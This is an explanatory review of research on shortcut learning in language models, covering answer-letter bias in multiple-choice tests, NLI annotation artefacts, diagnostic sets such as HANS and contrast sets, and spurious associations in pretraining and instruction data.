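On multiple-choice tests, the leaning is a preference for certain options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, partly on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama-30B got 53.1% right. Its score rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly, the model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

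Option A is also the first in the list, so a model that favours it might prefer either the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues computed GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. This was 5.5 points with the normal layout and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that any letter could come first, but it fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. They concluded that the preference was mainly for letters. Some other models still had a pronounced preference without any letters, so position matters too, though less regularly.

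Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction instead. It estimates the model's preference for each letter by asking a small share of the questions with the options in several orders. In an invented example with two options, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2 when the right answer is at A, and 0.5 to each when the options are swapped. Multiplying the two probabilities for each letter and taking the square root gives 0.63 for A and 0.32 for B, or two thirds and one third after rescaling. Dividing the model's probabilities by these preferences and rescaling again gives the right answer a probability of two thirds in either order. For the remaining questions, the method divides by the average preference from the sample, so each question is asked in only one order.

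The method makes the questionable assumption that a model's preference for certain option letters and its assessment of what the options say don't affect each other. Zheng and colleagues found that the corrections mostly changed low-confidence answers, which suggests that a preference for A matters mainly when the model is unsure of the answer.

*Look at the Text* (2024) raises a different objection. Zheng and colleagues took their open models' answers from the first-token probabilities. But a chatbot answers in sentences, and its written answer may depend less on the order of the options than those probabilities do.

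### Newer models

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in each position. A model that picks the same option in every rotation therefore spreads its answers evenly over the letters, even if that option is wrong. Only questions on which the model picks different options in different rotations can make the letter totals uneven.

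The usual scores for letter preference therefore combine how often the model changes its answer with how strongly the changing answers favour particular letters. Suppose one model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions, and 40% of its answers to those questions are A. Another changes its answer on only 10%, but 85% of its answers to those are A. If each model's remaining answers are spread evenly over the four letters, both choose A 31% of the time overall, although the second model's preference is stronger and affects fewer questions.

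The share of questions whose answers changed fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, the changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. Better models therefore show less letter bias partly because they are unsure less often. Dividing out the preference for letters, as Zheng and colleagues do, made the changes less skewed towards particular letters but hardly reduced their number. Combining the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse removed about a third of the changes, but in some of those cases the model then gave the same wrong answer each time.

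Small models can still have an extreme leaning. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the answer options from Ukrainian examinations for judges without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the items. It scored 29.2%, but always answering A would have scored almost as much, so the score is little evidence of legal knowledge. To correct for this leaning, Ovcharov placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the results. A model that ignores what the options say then gets exactly 25%, however strongly it favours A. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above that, so it was finding clues in the options. The model that most favoured one position was not the one that gained most from the content of the options.

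The largest models seem to lean much less. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which had models choose among candidate answers to questions about videos, reports no statistically detectable preference for A in GPT-5.6 Sol or Muse after accounting for the candidates they were offered. It still concludes that position bias "narrows at the frontier but does not disappear". The leaning is also harder to measure in closed models, because users often can't see the models' probabilities. *RBCorr* (2026) notes that users can estimate it by sampling many answers instead, but less precisely.

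It is unclear whether current models favour particular letters or particular positions. Ovcharov replaced the letters with Cyrillic letters or digits, and the models avoided the first position about as much as before. This suggests that the bias is towards positions, though the models could also have preferences among the new symbols. *Selecting or Solving?* couldn't separate the two explanations because its options were always labelled in alphabetical order.

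### Does label bias need a spurious feature?

A spurious feature is a property of the input, but a model can lean towards a label without using any such property. This is clearest when models write multiple-choice questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that Llama models tended to put the right answer at A in several settings, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost none put it at D as often as at the other positions. These models had no list of options to read, so features of a list could not have caused these leanings. Common-token bias is similar, since it depends on the label names and how often they occur in other text.

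The answer is less clear for majority-label and recency bias. If the whole prompt counts as the input, the number of favourable examples in it is a feature that the model relies on too much. But this feature is the same for every review judged with that prompt, so it can't explain why the model gets some reviews right and others wrong, and nobody could split the test reviews by it to measure a gap in performance.

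*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) adds an intermediate case, which it calls domain-label bias, where words typical of a task's subject matter push the model towards one label. Like a spurious feature, these words are in the input, but they occur throughout the dataset and so shift most of the answers in the same direction.

Training data may contribute to a preference for C, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the preference came from data in which C was the right answer too often, position would be an ordinary spurious feature. However, Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

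A leaning in a model's answers can produce a gap in its performance. Suppose an NLI model ignores word overlap but leans towards entailment, so that it gets 90% right when the label is entailment and 70% right otherwise. If 80% of the pairs with high overlap are entailments, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% on those pairs. If only 20% of the pairs with low overlap are entailments, it scores 74% on them. Mikula and colleagues' procedure would then find a gap of up to 12 points for a feature that the model doesn't use.

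The remedy is to compare pairs that have the same label, where a model that only leans towards one answer would show no gap. A model that always answered "entailment" would still score 0% and 100% on the two kinds of passive sentence in HANS, just as BERT did, but BERT's 84% on the ordinary test rules that out. Calibration also separates the two cases. It would help the model that leans, but it divides every prediction by the same numbers, so it can't correct a model that predicts "entailment" only when the words match.

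## Diagnostic datasets and what each can show

When a model does worse on one group of ordinary test questions than on another, the questions may differ in difficulty. Researchers have therefore designed tests that control the suspected feature by hiding the rest of the input, choosing cases where the feature points to the wrong answer, or editing the feature out of the text. The results can be evidence that a dataset rewards a shortcut, that a particular model relies on it, or that the model fails on cases unlike its training data. Researchers often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

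### Hiding the premise

Neither sentence in an NLI pair should reveal much about the label on its own. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, using only which words and two-word sequences occur. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, while always giving the most common label would get 34.3% and 35.4% respectively.

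One of SNLI's premises is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The three hypotheses are:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment).
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral).
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction).

Someone who had read a few hundred SNLI hypotheses could probably label others without seeing the premise. Hypotheses with vague numbers are usually labelled entailment, those that state a purpose neutral, and those with negation contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these patterns to the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. The workers saw one example, about two dogs running through a field, in which the entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors" and the neutral one ended with "to catch a stick". Length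 is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. These included SNLI, where it reached 69.0% accuracy, and SPR, which other researchers had generated automatically from annotations of verbs and their arguments. On SPR it reached 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%). On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label.

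A model can score well without the premise by using background knowledge rather than annotators' habits. One hypothesis in these datasets is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and anyone who knows some biology would expect a science text to support it. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be legitimate, though it isn't quite what NLI is meant to test.

The hypothesis-only test also works on hypotheses written by language models. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which crowdworkers wrote. The models' hypotheses therefore seem to share patterns that the crowdworkers' hypotheses lack.

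These results are evidence about datasets, because a classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to use whatever clues it contains. A model that sees both sentences could compare them instead. To find out whether such models also rely on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"). DIIN, the best of the three networks they tested, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy questions and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that these networks rely heavily on artefacts.

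That conclusion seems too strong. A network that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got none of the Hard questions right, but DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right. Some of the gap may also exist because unusual hypotheses are harder to judge. The Hard questions also contain artefacts, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, which is a new artefact.

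### Changing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested a model's use of the premise more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SNLI, where it got 70% right from hypotheses alone and 91% from complete pairs. They then collected pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

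Their test has 50 pairs for each of the six possible changes of label. The full model's accuracy was:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so the model used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore the premise, but does not prove that they do.

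They also describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, although one figure is 42%. With only 50 pairs, that figure could be off by about 14 points, but it is still much lower than the rest. The model may have relied on features typical of neutral hypotheses, such as a stated purpose. These pairs may also be hard for the model, because the edited premise has to establish a detail that the original writer chose for being uncertain.

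In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions and 0.62 for neutral hypotheses. Its main clues for contradictions were words like "not" and "nobody". Yet Srikanth and Rudinger's full model, which had access to the whole input, performed best when an edit turned a contradiction into an entailment. How well a clue predicts a label therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much a full model relies on it.

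*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. It found that models given the whole input may still rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data. Srikanth and Rudinger's title is therefore too general, but they are right to distinguish what a model can do from what it does.

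### HANS and its three rules

McCoy and colleagues started from rules that a model might have learned and built HANS from cases where those rules fail. They chose three, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This is the rule that fails for the doctor and the actor.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
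- Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. A program filled each template with nouns and verbs to make 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. They chose the vocabulary so that a model couldn't use plausibility as a clue. For example, they left out pairs about students reading books, because a model could rule out the reverse as implausible. They also made sure that verbs such as "believed" occurred often enough in MultiNLI in the constructions they needed.

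BERT's results were similar for all three rules:

| Rule | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

A model that applied the rules without exception would score 100% in one column and 0% in the other. BERT's averages came close, but its accuracy in the second column varied widely between templates. It got 39% right on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got about 50% right when the hypothesis was a clause introduced by a word like "if" or "unless", and 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause of the same kind of sentence. For example, "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" doesn't imply that the doctors resigned, but BERT answered every pair of this kind as if it did. Overlap therefore can't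 be the only thing that determined BERT's answers.

### Making each answer right once and wrong once

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which the model gets a claim and a reason and must choose the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge about the world that nobody had given BERT.

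In 64% of the questions, exactly one of the two assumptions contains the word "not", and that assumption is the right one 61% of the time. On the test questions alone, it is right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so BERT must have used other clues as well. When Niven and Kao removed both the claim and the reason, BERT's best run still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Restoring only the reason added four points, and restoring only the claim added two. Niven and Kao add these up to 77% and conclude that clues in the wording account for BERT's entire performance. The sum is weak evidence for this, because a model could gain the four points by understanding the reason.

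Niven and Kao's next experiment provides much better evidence. They added a copy of every question to the test with the claim negated. Negation swaps the right and wrong assumptions, so each assumption is right once and wrong once. For example, "Google is a harmful monopoly" fits with other search engines redirecting to Google. A model that ignores the claim picks the same assumption in both copies and scores exactly 50%. After training on the original questions, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

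BERT's overall accuracy was at chance level, but it probably wasn't guessing. If it still got about 70% of the original questions right, it must have got only about 30% of the negated copies right, because it was choosing the same assumption whether the claim was affirmed or denied. The experiment shows that BERT wasn't following the argument, but not which clues it used, or whether it ignored the claim or read it and missed the negation.

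### Editing real examples

Niven and Kao could reverse every answer by negating the claim, but most tasks have no such rule, so somebody has to edit the examples individually. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that the people who build a dataset should do this themselves. They take an ordinary test example and make small edits that usually change the right answer. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set.

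In one dataset, the task is to say which of two events came first. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", the picking came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order and changes almost nothing else. Any misleading clue in the rest of the sentence remains, but the correct answer is now different.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that one person could produce roughly 1,000 good examples in about a week. Models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. The researchers also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right. High consistency is hard to achieve even for a model that uses no shortcuts. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each example right, and its errors are independent, it will get all four examples in a set right only 41%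 of the time.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one proves that a model has the boundary between answers in the wrong place, but passing one doesn't prove that the boundary is right, because no set of edits covers every possibility. They say the same of challenge sets and ordinary tests.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that the sentiment was reversed, the text stayed coherent and nothing was changed unnecessarily. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8. A Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network than BERT, classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones. BERT lost less accuracy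 on the revised reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers rewrote the premises of SNLI pairs.

Spurious features in the originals may explain only part of the drop, and the rest may come from differences in how reviewers and editors write. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the Bi-LSTM on the revised reviews instead, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. The revised reviews therefore seem to have regularities of their own, perhaps because editors reverse a sentiment in a few blunt ways. The revisions also depend on who makes them. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%.

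Srikanth and Rudinger's results look rather similar to those of Kaushik and colleagues, though the two papers emphasise opposite conclusions. In both, models trained on SNLI lost accuracy when tested on edited premises. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% on ordinary pairs to 73% on edited ones, and BERT's fell further. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models and the selection of pairs differed. But a model can use the premise and still rely too much on the hypothesis, which is probably what both teams observed.

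### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial collection, a person writes examples while a model tries to answer them, and the dataset consists of those the model gets wrong. AdversarialQA applies this to questions about passages. Suppose a writer starts with SQuAD's passage about precipitation and asks what causes it to fall, and the model correctly answers "gravity". The writer then tries something less direct, such as what would have to be missing for it to stay in the air. If the model now picks "atmospheric water vapor", the writer has a question for the dataset. (This exchange is invented.)

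Simple matching seems to fail on many of the questions in AdversarialQA, which would explain why the model that Mikula and colleagues trained on that dataset relied less on word distance.

An adversarial dataset is seriously flawed as a test, though, because it exaggerates the weaknesses of the model used to build it and of similar models. Its examples were selected because that model got them wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) is a dataset of this kind, written in three rounds. *UNMASK* reports that a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI with a debiasing method scored about 23% on the first round and 28% to 30% on the other two, while random guessing among three labels would score about 33%. The model probably scored below chance because the writers kept examples on which a model much like BERT was confidently wrong.

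For this reason, Gardner and colleagues chose to write their contrast sets without a model. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because they think this can subtly bias the data. A low adversarial score also doesn't show which rule caused the model's errors, since writers will use whatever makes the model fail.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

All these tests require somebody to suspect a shortcut first, or to edit examples by hand. *UNMASK* automates both. On MultiNLI it works as follows:

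1. A language model reads 5,000 pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
2. The program repairs or discards faulty code and merges patterns that are nearly the same, which left 172.
3. It counts how often each pattern occurs with each label, keeps the associations that are statistically significant in two separate parts of the data, and selects the ten best.
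4. It looks at pairs that have the pattern but a different label from the usual one. If the model under test predicts the usual label more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes through. All ten did.
5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, edits the pattern out of a pair without changing the correct label. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, checks that the label still holds.
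6. The program compares the probability that the tested model gives the usual label before and after the edit. A significant fall counts as evidence that the model relies on the pattern.

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa. Removing overlap (more than two shared words) reduced the probability of entailment by 15.0 percentage points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis reduced the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points, and shortening hypotheses that were much longer than their premises reduced the probability of neutral by 11.1 points. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same data, so word counts alone could not have predicted this difference.

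The tenth pattern pairs a word like "always" or "every" in the premise with one like "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It has the strongest association with its label of the ten, but it failed the last step for both models. The paper takes this as proof that models don't necessarily rely on a pattern that is strongly associated with a label. However, the average fall was 7.4 points, which is larger than the fall for two of the patterns that passed for BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

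*UNMASK* also tested BERT on sentiment analysis, where the selected patterns were lists of words such as "stupid" and "superb". Removing them had almost no effect, and none of the 13 testable patterns passed. The paper presents this as the correct result, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But the edit has to preserve the sentiment, so it will often replace "stupid" with another unfavourable word. Even a model that relied entirely on counting unfavourable words would hardly change its answer, so the result is weak evidence that BERT has no shortcut here.

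The results for overlap have a similar problem. To reduce overlap without changing the label, GPT-4o has to replace shared words with paraphrases, and a model might become less sure of an entailment because the paraphrase is harder to recognise. GPT-4o also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on what that pattern contributes.

### Does a low HANS score reveal a shortcut?

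An average fall of 15 points on ordinary pairs is considerable, but it's much less dramatic than BERT's failure on HANS. Joshi and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words:

| Model | Test | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
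| BERT-base | MultiNLI, high overlap | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI, high overlap | 97.1% | 93.6% |

If the models answered "entailment" whenever the words matched, they would do badly on both tests. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires grammatical knowledge that is rarely needed for MultiNLI. For example, a model has to know how "probably" affects an inference to recognise that "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors". A model that never learned this could fail even if it had no overlap rule. Some of the drop on HANS may therefore reflect unfamiliar constructions.

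Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the errors, because they all go in one direction. BERT scored 100% on passives where the hypothesis follows and 0% on those where it doesn't, whereas a model that simply couldn't interpret passives should make mistakes of both kinds. The most plausible reading is that BERT can't interpret the unfamiliar construction and so relies on overlap to choose an answer.

High scores on MultiNLI don't show that the models avoid shortcuts. At an overlap threshold of 80%, a ten-word hypothesis can contain one word that isn't in the premise, and that word may be "not". A model could then answer correctly by using a second shortcut, the association between negation and contradiction. HANS overstates the problem relative to ordinary text, and the MultiNLI pairs may understate it.

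One way to separate the explanations would be to keep the passive construction and reduce the word overlap. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" could become "The physician was paid by the performer", which is still passive but shares far fewer words with "The doctor paid the actor". If BERT then stopped answering "entailment", overlap would be the likely cause of its mistake. If it still answered "entailment", the likely cause would be the passive.

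### Newer models and familiar tests

*UNMASK* reports recent scores for two older models, BERT and RoBERTa-base. On HANS as a whole, BERT got about 52% and RoBERTa-base 74.5%, while a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. *UNMASK* tests these two models because earlier work had established which spurious features each one uses. The scores don't show how the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 would do, because those models learn from far more text and usually answer from a prompt.

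A high score from one of those models would also be hard to interpret. HANS and the Hard versions of SNLI and MultiNLI have been on the web for years, so a newer model may have had them in its training data, which could raise its score. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates (about 8% of the size of MultiNLI) to BERT's training data, the model's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

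When the training was repeated with some templates held back, BERT's accuracy on passives where the hypothesis follows went from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, so BERT had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. The training did carry over to some other templates. It also helped on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Accuracy on the cases where overlap is misleading rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

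A model can score near-perfectly on HANS and still fail badly on closely related sentences. If the model may have seen HANS, it's safer to write new templates with new constructions, which takes little work because a program fills them in. The same caution applies to contrast sets and adversarial questions, though these take more work to replace.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Does the data reward a shortcut? | Does a given model rely on it? | Does the model fail on other valid cases? |
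|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only test | Yes, if the score is well above the most common label and world knowledge doesn't explain it | Not established | Not tested |
| Easy and Hard questions | Yes | Weak evidence, as Hard questions may be harder anyway | Only within the same dataset |
| HANS | Not tested | Good evidence when errors go one way, but unfamiliar grammar affects their number | Yes, for the constructions tested |
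| Niven and Kao's negated claims | Only together with the test that hides the claim and reason | Strong evidence that the model doesn't use the claim properly, without identifying the clue | Yes |
| Contrast sets and revised examples | Not tested directly | Some evidence, but editors add habits of their own | Yes |
| Adversarial collection | Not tested | Not established, as many weaknesses can produce an error | Yes, but exaggerated for the model used in collection |
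| *UNMASK* | Yes, for patterns that code can express | Good evidence, with the size of the effect as an upper limit | Not by itself, as it measures changes in probability |

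## Shortcuts in general-purpose language models

Unlike BERT, which was fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a chatbot that judges sentence pairs from a prompt has no labelled training set for the task. Any misleading association it uses may come from its pretraining text, its instruction-tuning data, or the examples in the prompt.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a shortcut "acquired" if the model picks it up from the examples in the prompt, and "instinctive" if the model has it whatever the examples are. A user can remove an acquired shortcut by choosing other examples, but not an instinctive one. General-purpose models may also learn more complicated associations than BERT does. A fine-tuned classifier has only one task and links a feature to a label. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language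 Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that general-purpose models link a task, a feature and a label. For example, "not" might push such a model towards "contradiction" when it recognises an NLI question, but not when it is translating.

### Conclusions the model already believes

The training data of a model trained on much of the web will include many of the statements that the model is later tested on. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B (Meta), GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) and PaLM-540B (Google) label a conclusion as following from a premise merely because the conclusion is familiar from training. They call this attestation bias.

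"George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". McKenna and colleagues kept the names and the conclusion but replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is as familiar as before but no longer follows. They did this to a whole dataset and relabelled every pair as non-entailment, so every "entailment" from a model counts as an error. When they checked the new pairs by hand, 86.6% were non-entailments, 9.6% were still entailments, and the rest were unclear.

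The researchers couldn't search the training text for each conclusion, so they asked the models whether it was true, false or unknown. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when it had judged the conclusion true, compared with 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. Some of this effect may come from pairs that were still entailments, because a vague conclusion follows from many premises and is also more likely to be true.

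McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in the sentences. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" entails "Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies", but models are unlikely to have read about Sloterdijk's exports. The models' answers changed when the names did, and McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve statements they have memorised.

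The second bias concerns word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore do fairly well by predicting entailment whenever the premise has the rarer wording. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" and the hypothesis is "Whiskey contains alcohol", and also when the two are swapped and the inference fails. A model that follows it will look as if it understands which way the inference runs. The three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when the premise was the rarer of the two. The frequencies came from Google's counts of words in books, because the models' training text was either too large to count or secret.

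LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so instruction data can't have caused their biases. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the hypothesis-only classifiers of Poliak and colleagues. In both cases the answer depends on the hypothesis, not the premise, but the classifiers learned from crowdworkers' habits in a labelled dataset. McKenna and colleagues suspect, however, that some of those fine-tuned classifiers also used remembered facts.

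Attestation doesn't fit the usual definition of a spurious feature very well, because pretraining text has no entailment labels for it to predict. The model has learned that certain statements are true, and it should use that knowledge when someone asks whether there are geysers in New Zealand. Using that knowledge is a shortcut only when the user wants to know what follows from a given premise. People make the same mistake, according to earlier work that McKenna and colleagues cite.

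### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied an association they had put into the pretraining text. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. The pretraining text described 10,000 of these people in 50 ways each, and a question-and-answer set for fine-tuning covered half of those 10,000.

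A number ρ between 0 and 1 controlled how much a surname revealed. With probability ρ, a person had the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise one drawn at random from all the possible values. If there are k values, the share of people who fit their surname is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 cities, for example, that is 90.1%. Wang and colleagues then tested methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Most of these methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities for the words of the answer. Others train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most of them failed when it was 0.9. The same thing happened when they gave the text to SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model already pretrained on ordinary text.

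They also trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about people who weren't in the text. The higher ρ was, the less often the models gave that answer when asked about another 5,000 such people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

The model may not have learned anything false here; its fault is presenting a guess about a stranger as a known fact. If the strangers follow the same pattern as everyone else, then at ρ = 0.9 guessing the city from the surname is right about nine times in ten. The wrong guesses concern people who don't fit their surname, and nothing in the name distinguishes them from those who do, so a detector that relies on the model's confidence can't find these errors. The paper also argues, using a simplified model of learning, that any learner that generalises well will pick up the association, while a learner that only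 memorises makes errors that are easy to detect but hardly generalises at all.

More seriously, accuracy also fell as ρ rose for 5,000 people, even though the pretraining text had stated the facts about each of them 50 times. This is a shortcut in the full sense because the model had better information and didn't use it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They had no ρ for real text, so they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the thing named in the question and the thing named in the model's answer, and divided by the number that mention either. If 60 articles mention one, 50 mention the other and 10 mention both, the ratio is 10/100 = 0.1. The higher the ratio, the higher the models' stated confidence and the more often they gave the same answer in ten attempts.

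A well-calibrated model would show some of this too, since right answers also tend to share articles with the question. The detectors provide better evidence, because they are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones at a given level of co-occurrence. On the two smaller models, they got steadily worse as co-occurrence rose, and at the highest level most were barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues didn't run them on GPT-5, because the detectors need access to a model's internals or probabilities.

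### Sentence patterns in instruction data

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on requests paired with good replies. Many of these pairs are made by putting examples from older datasets into a few fixed templates. If all the tweets to classify use one set of templates and all the articles to summarise use another, a model can identify the task from the template alone.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to rely on links between sentence patterns and subject areas, or domains. They describe a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, so "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A pattern is spuriously predictive of a domain if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. In one example, a model answered "France" to the prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has much the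 same pattern as the original question but no meaning.

A controlled test used Wikipedia facts about 10,225 subjects, each linking two names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. The facts covered four broad areas and were of 17 kinds, each with its own sentence pattern. The model had to supply the last word of training sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", which used the pattern for countries. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on the resulting 21,606 examples.

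They then tested five kinds of prompt:

- Exact: the wording from training.
- Synonym: the same pattern with words of similar meaning ("is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to").
- Antonym: the same pattern with words of opposite meaning.
- Disfluent: the same pattern filled with random words ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under").
- Paraphrase: the same meaning in a different pattern.

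They tested each kind of prompt first with facts from its own domain and then with facts from another, for instance by putting a place and its country into the pattern for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models.

| Prompt | 1B, own domain | 1B, other domain | 13B, own domain | 13B, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
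| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the 1B model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when the pattern moved to another domain, and the 13B model's score fell slightly further. The 7B model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. So the models, including the larger ones, had learned to connect patterns with kinds of fact.

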